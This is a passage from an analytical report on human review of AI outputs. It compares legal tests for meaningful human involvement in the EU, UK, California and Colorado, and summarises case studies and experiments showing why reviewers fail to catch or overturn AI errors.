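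In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million, the largest penalty so far under these rules, for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. *Automated decisions*, from the French regulator CNIL, which cooperated in the case, reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention", so the case did not test what counts as a real review. Uber said it would appeal and that its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. If the appeal examines what those reviews consisted of, the ruling could be much more useful than the fine. In a March 2025 consultation, which PPC Land summarises, the Dutch authority gave its draft view that reviewers need genuine authority to overrule an algorithm and must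 use it when the case warrants.

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Article 22B keeps strict limits on automated decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Article 22C permits other automated decisions if the organisation tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D allows ministers to specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

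Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Under the UK approach, companies have less reason to pay for real human involvement, because it usually only exempts them from the Article 22C safeguards. In the EU, it can make an otherwise prohibited decision lawful.

British organisations are still waiting for final guidance on what "meaningful" means. The UK data protection regulator, the ICO, published a draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March and took comments until 29 May. The draft was apparently still not final on 13 November, when the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) listed the guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming". According to the law firm Wiggin, the draft defines "decision" broadly. Inside Privacy notes that it also excludes systems that merely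 apply a rule a human has already set, such as declining a type of payment card.

Employers seem to need the guidance. Chambers reports that the ICO spoke to 30 of them between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many who automate recruitment are probably making solely automated decisions without realising it. A draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Thirty employers are too few to estimate a national rate, but managers would be likely to make this mistake if they assume that having a person somewhere in the process is enough.

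California builds the test into its definition of automated decision-making technology. The California Privacy Protection Agency adopted the regulations in July 2025, and the duties on automated decisions start on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that a system counts only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which it does not do if a person is sufficiently involved. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision. If all three conditions are met, the company does not have to offer advance notice about the tool, a chance to opt out of it or a human appeal. An earlier draft also required companies to consider the need for human involvement in their risk assessments, but the agency deleted this language, according to its *Final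 Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*.

Colorado reaches a similar result through the phrase "materially influence". Software falls under the Act only if its output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome. The Colorado Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two readings of this test. Under Standard 1, a factor is trivial only if its effect is "trifling, trivial, or incidental", and it isn't trivial merely because other factors mattered more. A deployer could show that the output had no real influence by proving, for instance, that the decision-maker recorded an independent judgement before seeing it. Standard 2 is more generous to deployers, because an output can count as trivial if other information played a significantly larger role and the decision-maker understood that information and had authority to act on it.

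The October draft adopted Standard 2, according to Crenshaw, who welcomed the choice. A company in Colorado can therefore also keep its tool outside the Act by having a competent person do substantial independent work. The company must be able to prove that this work was done, because both standards presume that the tool influenced the decision if the decision-maker saw an output about the person affected and the decision agreed with it.

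The Chamber objects to this presumption, arguing that agreement is not evidence of influence and that a rule which treats careful and careless reviewers alike removes the incentive to review carefully. The first argument is right. If a tool and a reviewer each give the correct yes-or-no answer 95% of the time, independently of each other, they will agree in about 90% of cases.

The second half is weaker, because the presumption is rebuttable and a careful reviewer will have left evidence to rebut it. The deployer can tell whether a reviewer agreed after an hour's work or after five seconds, but the rejected applicant cannot, so it seems fair to make the deployer produce that evidence.

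Exemptions of this kind give companies a reason to pay for proper review before a decision, when it can still prevent the harm. But each company judges for itself whether its review was good enough, and if it decides that it was, it need not send the notices that would prompt anyone to question this. An applicant therefore cannot tell an exempt company from one that has only nominal review and wrongly believes it is exempt.

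### The EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, by contrast, most duties depend on what a system is for, not on how much a human did in a particular case. High-risk uses include recruitment, education, credit and law enforcement. Article 14 requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them.

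Neither article generally requires anyone to approve each output. A human on the loop, who watches while output takes effect automatically and can intervene, may satisfy both. Certain remote biometric identification systems, such as facial recognition, are an exception, because two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. Article 14 also concerns what the system enables people to do, so a developer can build an excellent override button and comply even if the deployer's staff don't have time to use it.

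The EU's July 2026 amendments postponed these duties because the technical standards were not ready. According to the law firm Cooley, the December 2027 date covers stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and the August 2028 date covers AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The Act has its own exemption for tools that leave the decision to people. Under Article 6(3), a system on the high-risk list is exempt from most of the duties if it does not materially influence decisions, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human assessment. The exemption never applies if the system profiles people. The developer decides whether its product qualifies, as deployers do under the American laws, but must still register the product in an EU database,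 which leaves a public record of who has claimed the exemption. The European Commission proposed dropping this duty in 2025, but Parliament and the member states refused.

### One job applicant under each law

Suppose a company receives 200 applications for a job. A generative AI tool condenses each CV and covering letter into half a page, and a manager reads the summaries and invites ten people to interview. A plain summary lists jobs, dates and qualifications, while an evaluative one adds a line such as "limited management experience, unlikely to suit the role".

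In Colorado, the plain summary is probably exempt. The Act excludes tools that people use "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review, although the clause ends with the odd words "of administrative processing", which could narrow the exclusion. A separate exemption applies to summaries for human review that contain no recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. The Attorney General's draft defines an inference to include any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion", so the Act probably covers the evaluative summary. If the manager read that summary and rejected the applicant, the presumption of influence applies. The company could rebut the presumption by showing that the manager also studied the CV and relied mainly on it.

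If it can't, all 190 rejected applicants are entitled to an explanation and can ask for human review. If a tenth of them ask for review and each review takes half an hour, the work comes to nine and a half hours over 45 days. A large employer would struggle to call that commercially unreasonable.

Colorado's Act excludes general chatbots if nobody markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and their terms of use prohibit that use. A manager who pastes CVs into such a chatbot does intend that use, which may defeat the exclusion, but the Act does not say whose intention counts.

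California's rules apply only if the company is large enough or handles enough personal data. If it does, the summary's wording matters less than what the manager does with it. A manager who understands the tool's weaknesses, also reads the CV and chooses freely provides human involvement, so the rules don't apply with either kind of summary. If the manager reads only the summaries, the company will have trouble showing that anyone analysed the "other relevant information". Even then, it may not have to offer applicants an opt-out or an appeal. Zweifel-Keegan explains that this duty does not cover tools that solely assess ability to do the job, provided they work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate.

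In the UK, a hiring decision counts as solely automated if the manager had no meaningful involvement in it. The involvement of a manager who opens the CVs and sometimes departs from the tool's recommendations is probably meaningful, while that of one who invites whichever ten candidates the tool recommended is probably not. According to Mondaq, the ICO's draft guidance tells businesses to be more cautious about tools that make final hiring decisions than about those that only analyse candidates' data. A solely automated decision is still lawful with the Article 22C safeguards, unless it relies on sensitive data, in which case the stricter limits in Article 22B apply. A decision could easily rely on sensitive data by accident, for example if an applicant mentions an illness to explain a career gap and the tool's output draws on it.

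The GDPR raises much the same question in the EU, with harsher consequences, because without meaningful human involvement the company needs one of the three exceptions. Under SCHUFA, if the manager draws strongly on the line "unlikely to suit the role" in the evaluative summary, that line may itself be the automated decision. However, the court was ruling on a numerical score, and it is unclear whether it would treat a sentence of prose the same way.

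Under the AI Act, the evaluative summary will be high-risk from December 2027, however diligent the manager is, because the Act lists evaluating candidates as a high-risk use and predicting a person's performance at work is profiling. The plain summary probably qualifies for the exemption for preparatory tasks, if its developer registers it.

Most of these laws treat a plain summary as harmless or nearly so, which seems too lenient for generative AI. A plain summary can leave out the two years an applicant spent running a department, or list a degree they don't hold. Because it contains no opinion, it falls outside Colorado's draft definition. A manager who reads only the summary can then reject a qualified person on false facts, and in Colorado that person probably has no right under the Act to have the decision reconsidered.

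### Drafting that none of the tests cover

The applicant's case at least falls within the subject of these laws, which is decisions about particular people. Most everyday uses of generative AI do not, because a memo, a marketing email, a block of code or a research report is not such a decision. The filing in *Mata*, Deloitte's report for the Australian government and CNET's finance articles would fall outside every test in the table even if the laws had been in force there at the time. The American judges' rulings come a little closer, because the AI Act classes tools intended to help judges research and apply the law as high-risk, though a general chatbot used by an intern probably isn't such a tool.

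The insurer's letters are a less obvious case. A false promise about cover can cost a customer far more than a rejected application for a store card. But a letter that explains a policy does not make a decision about the customer, so Article 22 and its British successor do not apply. The AI Act's entry on insurance concerns risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. California's list of significant decisions does not include insurance. Colorado's does, but Colorado's Act exempts drafting tools and the routine "communication of decisions", and it treats insurers as compliant in their insurance business if they are subject to a separate state insurance law.

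For this kind of work, the reviewer's duties come from negligence law, professional rules, contracts and the employer's policy. For some published text, they also come from the labelling exemption in Article 50(4). Apart from a few court rules on citations, these sources seldom specify in advance what the reviewer must read or know. An employee who thinks the workload makes proper checking impossible therefore cannot cite a statutory definition of review that the job fails to meet.

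## What lets a reviewer overturn an output in practice, and what stops them?

An employer can formally permit a reviewer to overturn outputs by adding one line to a job description and a reject button to the screen. Most laws on automated decisions require this permission in some form. Giving the reviewer the practical ability to overturn outputs is harder, because the reviewer must also know when to reject one and be able to bear the consequences at work.

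### Four conditions

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out what practical power consists of. It takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and defines a person's oversight of a system as effective if and only if they meet four conditions. Suppose one of the insurer's AI-drafted letters wrongly tells a customer that their policy covers flood damage. The table gives one way the letter's reviewer could fail each condition.

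| Condition | What it requires | How the reviewer could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | The reject button works, but the software sends every unresolved letter at midnight anyway |
| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the situation, including the risk and how to reduce it | The screen shows the letter but not the policy |
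| Self-control | The person can decide on any available action and carry it out | This is the 280th letter of the day, and the reviewer can no longer concentrate |
| Fitting intentions | The person wants to do what the role is for | The reviewer sees the mistake, but has a quota to meet and approves the letter |

All four conditions are matters of degree, and how much of each is enough depends on the stakes. On this account, anyone who meets the first three is morally responsible for the result, so an effective reviewer is a morally responsible one who also wants to do the job properly.

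The midnight mailing is a pseudo-option, Sterz and colleagues' term for a choice that only seems to make a difference. Their own examples are a broken stop button and a workplace that ignores the person's actions by default. They distinguish these from options that are real but unattractive, such as halting a whole production line for no reason.

Under this distinction, reviewers who expect punishment for overturning still have causal power, because their reject button works. If they know that the letter is wrong and approve it to keep their job, the definition seems to put the failure in their intentions, even though the employer created the problem. They would also count as morally responsible for the false promise. The account does allow several people to share responsibility; otherwise, it would make the reviewer a moral crumple zone again. The paper's examples of lost self-control are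 things like boredom, exhaustion and seizures, not threats from a manager, though one could argue that a serious enough threat also removes self-control, since the paper requires people to be free in their actions "in a relevant sense".

The conditions may also affect one another. In an experiment about overseeing a drone that crashed, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These feelings do not show that the participants knew less. Still, a reviewer who has learned that rejections change nothing may reasonably stop trying to understand the output.

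### Why approving is usually the safer choice

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, lists the belief that human operators have authority as one of several flawed assumptions about oversight. Its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes operators who could override a system but leave its output alone because they fear the consequences if the output later proves correct. Others feel unqualified to challenge a system that works on complex or specialised data.

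The second group may have a point, because a reviewer who is not an expert is often sensible to defer to software that is usually right, and more so as the software improves. The EDPS gives no figures on how common either reaction is. Its example also shows that reviewers may lack the formal authority to intervene. In 2020, the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

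A simple calculation shows how fear of being wrong can lead a reviewer to approve an output they suspect. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a finding from any study. Suppose that the reviewer thinks only about the consequences for themselves. They will overturn an output only if

*p* × *q* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C* + *E*

The left side is the blame the reviewer can expect for approving the output. Here *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *q* is the chance that someone traces a passed error back to the reviewer, and *B* is the blame they then get. The right side is the burden they can expect from overturning it. *C* is the harm to them from a false overturn, which is the rejection of a correct output, and *E* is the effort of overturning, such as writing down reasons and finding a replacement.

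If *p* is 0.1, *q* is 0.3, *B* is 20, *C* is 1 and *E* is 2, the left side is 0.6 and the right side is 2.9, so the reviewer approves. If the employer would lose 100 from a passed error, its expected loss from that approval is 10.

With the other numbers unchanged, the reviewer overturns an output only when it has more than about a 43% chance of being wrong. Suppose replacing an output costs the employer 4, whether or not the original was wrong. The employer would then want a replacement whenever the chance of an error exceeds 4%. Between 4% and 43%, the reviewer knowingly approves outputs that the employer would want rejected.

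Tracing more errors does not solve this on its own. Even tracing every passed error to the reviewer would raise the left side only to 2, which is still less than 2.9.

Real reviewers are often better than this one. Many would reject the flood letter simply because they don't want a customer to lose their home and then discover that they have no cover. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer already has a fair idea of *p*, and forming one can take hours for a long document. Still, the calculation shows that an employer can get bad approvals from a competent reviewer who is acting reasonably.

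Insecure employment probably makes reviewers more reluctant to overturn outputs. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, argues that the person in the loop is often a senior employee whom the company let go and then hired back as a contractor to supervise the software, but gives no count of such cases. A contractor who annoys a client may get no more work, which makes wrongly overturning an output riskier.

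*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to the design of oversight jobs and suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely. That seems right for a bored reviewer, but more interesting work would not remove the pressure of a quota.

### Workplaces that discouraged overturning

The clearest cases come from older systems that sorted people or calculated numbers, not from generative AI.

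Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to put unemployed people into one of three categories, which determined how much help they got. According to the EDPS, advisers had formal authority to override the category, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Advisers also had excessive workloads and no clear guidelines on when to override. The way the software presented its results made it hard to judge whether they suited a particular person.

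In Australia, the Robodebt scheme of 2016 to 2019 compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices based on the differences. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. The EDPS treats this as a failure of fitting intentions, since staff in theory had the power and understanding to intervene. That reading is awkward because management set the targets, and a conscientious employee would have had to miss them.

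#### UnitedHealth

Much more detail is available about a dispute at UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, which Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated in 2023 for the health news site STAT. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces their articles. UnitedHealth acquired an algorithm called nH Predict when it bought the company NaviHealth in 2020. The algorithm compares a patient with six million earlier ones and estimates how many days the patient will need in a nursing home after leaving hospital. It is a predictive system and does not generate text.

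NaviHealth's case managers gathered the medical records, ran the algorithm and could recommend a longer stay. A physician then decided whether the insurer would keep paying. According to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, a case manager's target for 2022 was to keep stays within 3% of the length the algorithm predicted. NaviHealth tightened the target to less than 1% for 2023.

The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group. If the algorithm allotted ten patients a total of 100 days, they could stay 101. One case manager had 27 patients. If the algorithm gave each of them 17 days, or 459 in total, the target would allow fewer than five extra days for the whole group. A nursing home association described a patient who needed intravenous medicine for 16 days beyond the algorithm's prediction. Such a patient would need more than three times the extra days allowed for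 the group, so other patients would have to leave early for the case manager to meet the target.

Such a target changes the reviewer's calculation, because an extra day counts against the case manager even if the patient clearly needs it. If every overturn, right or wrong, adds a penalty of 4 to the right side of the inequality above, the reviewer never overturns anything, even when certain that the output is wrong.

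Rank also affected who could overturn an output. In 2021, case managers complained to one another that physicians were refusing longer stays for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor told them that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". The case managers had read the notes but could only recommend a longer stay, and the decision was made by physicians who, on this account, did not always read them. Managers asked whether employees who repeatedly pushed for stays beyond the predicted date needed retraining.

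Former employees told STAT that missing the length-of-stay target could get them disciplined and possibly fired. One of them, Amber Lynch, said that NaviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including that target. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload, so her firing can't be attributed to the target alone.

UnitedHealth denies using the tool to refuse care or giving staff incentives to do so. It says medical directors make these decisions under the rules of Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. A NaviHealth spokesperson did not dispute that the 1% target existed, but described it as one of several measures, which managers did not apply to individual patients. The target's existence is therefore well established, but the claim that staff suffered for missing it comes from former employees and a lawsuit.

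That lawsuit, which patients' families filed in November 2023, alleges that UnitedHealth "disciplined and terminated" employees who deviated from the predictions, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *UnitedHealth faces lawsuit over AI, Medicare Advantage care denials*. The surviving contract and good-faith claims concern whether UnitedHealth kept its promise to customers that clinical staff and physicians would decide their insurance claims. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* required the company to hand over documents, going back to November 2017, on the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors who recommend care. These documents could settle much of the argument about incentives, but no court has yet ruled on whether the allegations are true. Under the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling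 Order* (2026), the case will not be ready for trial until about December 2027.

The 90% error rate often quoted for nH Predict comes from this lawsuit. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) explains that the figure is the alleged share of appealed denials that were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Patients with the strongest cases were probably the most likely to appeal, so the figure does not give the error rate for everyone else. The 0.2% appeal rate is better evidence of the pressure on staff. If it is roughly right, a wrongful denial almost never came back to the person who recommended it, while every extra day a patient spent in a nursing home appeared in that person's monthly figures.

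Software can also make disagreement nearly impossible. Potter describes a separate suit against the insurer Cigna, which is contesting the case. The plaintiffs allege that a system called PxDx let doctors deny claims in batches, at about one claim a second. If the allegation is true, the doctors had no time to open each file, even though they had the authority to overturn any denial.

#### Does this carry over to generative AI?

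A reviewer has more freedom to change text than to change a number. A case manager could not change 17 days to 33 unnoticed, but the insurer's employee can delete the sentence about flood damage and send the rest of the letter, and perhaps nobody will record this as an overturn.

Volume targets apply more easily to generative AI. Robodebt's managers counted debt notices, and an insurer can count letters the same way. An employer could also measure how much of each draft its staff keep and treat heavy editing as inefficient, which would make the use of generative AI much more like the UnitedHealth case.

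### The reviewer's own bias

Employers can have good reasons to limit overturning. American nursing homes had made money for decades by keeping some patients longer than necessary, and one former NaviHealth worker supported the algorithm because it was meant to get people home sooner. Reviewers may also overturn outputs for reasons unrelated to their quality. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees university admissions and rejects the system's high rankings of people of colour. They also mention people in badly designed jobs who overwrite outputs to feel needed.

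The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested how reviewers' preferences interact with an AI's in hiring and lending. For the study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers against the clock to simulate work. They also played a game in which they received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much to give back.

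The researchers then trained two kinds of AI to predict who would do well. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, and the "fair" AI left out gender and nationality. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants twelve times. They earned more if the applicant they chose had performed well. 460 participants had no AI, 474 had recommendations from the fair AI, and 477 had recommendations from the generic AI. The researchers told the group with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

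Despite the warning, the professionals were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. They did not follow either very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by following the AI every time.

Without an AI, the professionals' choices favoured women and Germans, although 51% had said beforehand that they preferred male applicants. With the fair AI, the gender bias disappeared but the nationality bias did not. With the generic AI, their choices disfavoured women and Italians. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices about equally in all three groups.

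These results support the worry about discretion. People who could ignore a fair recommendation often did, partly to suit their own preferences. But the results also count against telling reviewers to follow the system, which would help only if the system were fair. A reviewer who always followed the generic AI would presumably have discriminated more than these professionals did.

The experiment also helps test the four conditions. The professionals could choose either applicant, knew what the AI took into account, and had no manager or quota to worry about, but they still failed to prevent the generic AI's discrimination. The weak point may have been their intentions, since the researchers paid them for picking strong performers and not for being fair. By the researchers' measure, the generic AI was also the better predictor, at about 91% accuracy against 85%.

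In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, the professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. The sample is too small to generalise from, but what they said fits the Robodebt and UnitedHealth cases fairly well. The main experiment is also limited, because it used invented jobs and loans, average earnings were only about €6 in the hiring group and €4.40 in the banking group, and the AI gave grades instead of writing text. Participants also chose between people, so the results may not apply to a reviewer looking for a false sentence in a letter.

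The professionals asked for clearer guidance on when to override. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the fuller report on the experiment, recommends that organisations monitor the results of AI-assisted decisions for bias and let users justify their overrides. An organisation that keeps those justifications could find, for example, that one manager overturns recommendations mostly when they favour women.

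However, Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after each override may stop overriding when they expect to have no good explanation. If such a report raised the effort of overturning from 2 to 5 in the invented example, the reviewer would overturn only outputs with more than about an 86% chance of being wrong. This might deter a prejudiced reviewer, but it would also deter an honest one who is 80% sure that a letter promises cover the customer does not have.

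## How often do reviewers catch the errors?

Many errors get through because the reviewer never suspects them. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer identifies as wrong. It means little on its own, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error, so judging a reviewer also requires counting false overturns, the correct outputs that the reviewer rejects.

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 drafts, of which 5% are wrong. The reviewer catches 60% of the wrong drafts and rejects 2% of the correct ones.

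| | Wrong drafts | Correct drafts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer rejects | 30 (caught) | 19 (false overturns) | 49 |
| Reviewer approves | 20 (passed) | 931 | 951 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The reviewer lowers the error rate among the drafts that go out from 5% to about 2.1%, but also rejects 19 good drafts. This reviewer is useful, yet still signs off on 20 wrong drafts.

The employer can't see most of this table. It knows that the reviewer rejected 49 drafts, and it may hear about a few of the 20 errors from customers. Calculating the catch rate requires knowing which drafts are wrong, so the best figures come from experiments in which researchers planted errors or had an answer key. Most of these experiments tested doctors, so applying the results to lawyers, editors or insurance staff involves some guesswork.

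### When errors are rare

If the AI improves until only 0.5% of its drafts are wrong, a reviewer working at the same rates as before would catch 3 errors in 1,000 drafts, miss 2, and overturn about 20 correct drafts. Only about one in eight overturns would be right. A reviewer who learns that most of their overturns were mistaken has a good reason to overturn fewer drafts.

The catch rate would probably not stay at 60% anyway. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for tools, in a rough imitation of baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People who almost never find anything stop looking sooner and need stronger evidence before they report a find, so they also raise fewer false alarms.

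Attention is limited, and it makes sense to give less of it to something that nearly always works. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, covering aviation, medicine and the military, that explained both complacency and automation bias this way. If that is right, a reviewer who relaxes after 199 good drafts is responding sensibly, not lazily, and telling them to concentrate is unlikely to help for long.

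If the catch rate fell to 30%, the reviewer would catch one or two errors in 1,000 drafts and pass three or four, still far fewer than the 20 that got through when the AI was worse. Customers would be better off, but the reviewer would contribute very little for the same hours of work.

All this extrapolates from spotting a tool in a picture, which takes seconds and needs no expertise, to reviewing work such as a contract, which may take an hour. The experiments described below also use error rates far above 0.5%, because at that rate each doctor would have to review about 2,000 drafts to see ten errors.

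### Drafts and advice with planted errors

In one experiment that comes close to ordinary review work, 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area each received 18 messages of the kind that patients send through a clinic's website, with an AI-drafted reply to each. They could edit a reply before "sending" it. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the serious errors in four of the replies. One misspelt a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last attributed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

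In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, 20 physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the four wrong drafts. At least 13 missed each error, and only one physician addressed all four. Only five flagged the ketoacidosis. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the wrong replies without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, many must have edited something else in the reply and left the dangerous error in. An employer that counts edits as proof of careful review would have credited these physicians with reviewing carefully.

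The researchers suspected that the physicians' attention had slipped because most of the drafts were fine. If so, it slipped within a session of only 18 messages, even though more than a fifth of the drafts were wrong. The physicians may also have read less carefully than they would at work, since no real patient was at risk. They all worked from AI drafts, so the study does not show how many mistakes they would have made writing the replies themselves.

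Other experiments give the doctor advice instead of a finished draft. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in using AI. Each worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group got error-free suggestions, and the other got suggestions with clinically significant errors that the researchers had inserted. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) reports that the wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points. Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the average may understate the effect on those who did.

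The physicians could have spotted these errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians judged six cases with the help of ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations were deliberately wrong in three. Those who also saw cues about ChatGPT's reliability scored 7.6 points higher.

The most dramatic figures come from an experiment on mammograms, which did not involve generative AI. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

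| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups performed almost equally well, so a manager who looked only at those cases would see no reason to pay for experience. Experience helped when the suggestions were wrong, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of those cases wrong.

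These radiologists saw the AI's suggestion before forming a view. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts first estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images on their own. Two weeks later, they did it again with an AI's estimates beside the images. In about 7% of consultations, wrong advice led an expert to abandon an estimate that had been right. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. The 7% may look small beside the mammogram results because it appears to count all consultations, including the many where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone.

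### When a citation seems to support the AI

Developers often make AI systems cite their sources so that reviewers can check the output against them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested what physicians do with those citations. They built CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers a question and shows the passages it relied on.

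Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for 736 decisions in total. They first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer and its sources, but weren't told whether the answer was right. They rated whether each source supported CORA's answer and either kept or changed their own.

Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Together they corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. Rearranging the published counts shows how they did as reviewers of CORA:

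| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

CORA was wrong 92 times, and the physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of those cases. That is about a third, the same as the catch rate for patient messages, although two such different tasks probably match so closely by luck. (The top row contains a small puzzle. Six times, a physician switched to a wrong answer after CORA had agreed with their right one.)

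The 48 decisions in the second row matter most for safety, because the physician already had the right answer and only had to keep it. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when none of CORA's citations seemed to support its wrong answer, but in 8 of 23 (34.8%) when at least one did.

The physicians had good reason to take the citations seriously. CORA's answer was right 92.9% of the time when most of those who rated the question thought a source supported the answer, compared with 65.8% when they did not. Apparent support also helped physicians accept good advice. Among those who had started with a wrong answer when CORA was right, 76.9% switched if a citation seemed supportive and 34% if none did. Overall, relying on apparent support corrected far more answers than it made wrong.

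A source can seem to support a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues explain that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence that settles the question. For example, a guideline might confirm that a drug treats a rash but not say whether to try it first. A physician will notice the gap only by checking whether the source proves the answer, not just whether it is relevant.

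The main comparison is based on 48 decisions. The 95% confidence intervals run from 17% to 53% with apparent support and from 79% to 100% without it, so the difference is probably real but its size is very uncertain. The researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, and those already partly persuaded by it may have been more likely to see support for it. No group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the overall improvement may come from reconsidering alone.

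CORA's answers came from Llama 4 Scout, an older model that the researchers chose partly because a clinic can run it on its own computers. Current models would make fewer errors. In the researchers' benchmark, GPT-5 with the same search system answered 93% of a larger set of questions correctly. But nothing in the results suggests that physicians would be less likely to accept the errors that remain, and a stronger model's sources may well be more convincing.

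### Why the errors are hard to see

A reviewer can often tell that a human draft is careless from a clumsy paragraph or an unfinished table. Generative AI writes false sentences as fluently as true ones, so the reviewer gets no such warning. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* proposes that fluent explanations make advice more credible. This is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that directly tested whether fluency worsens automation bias.

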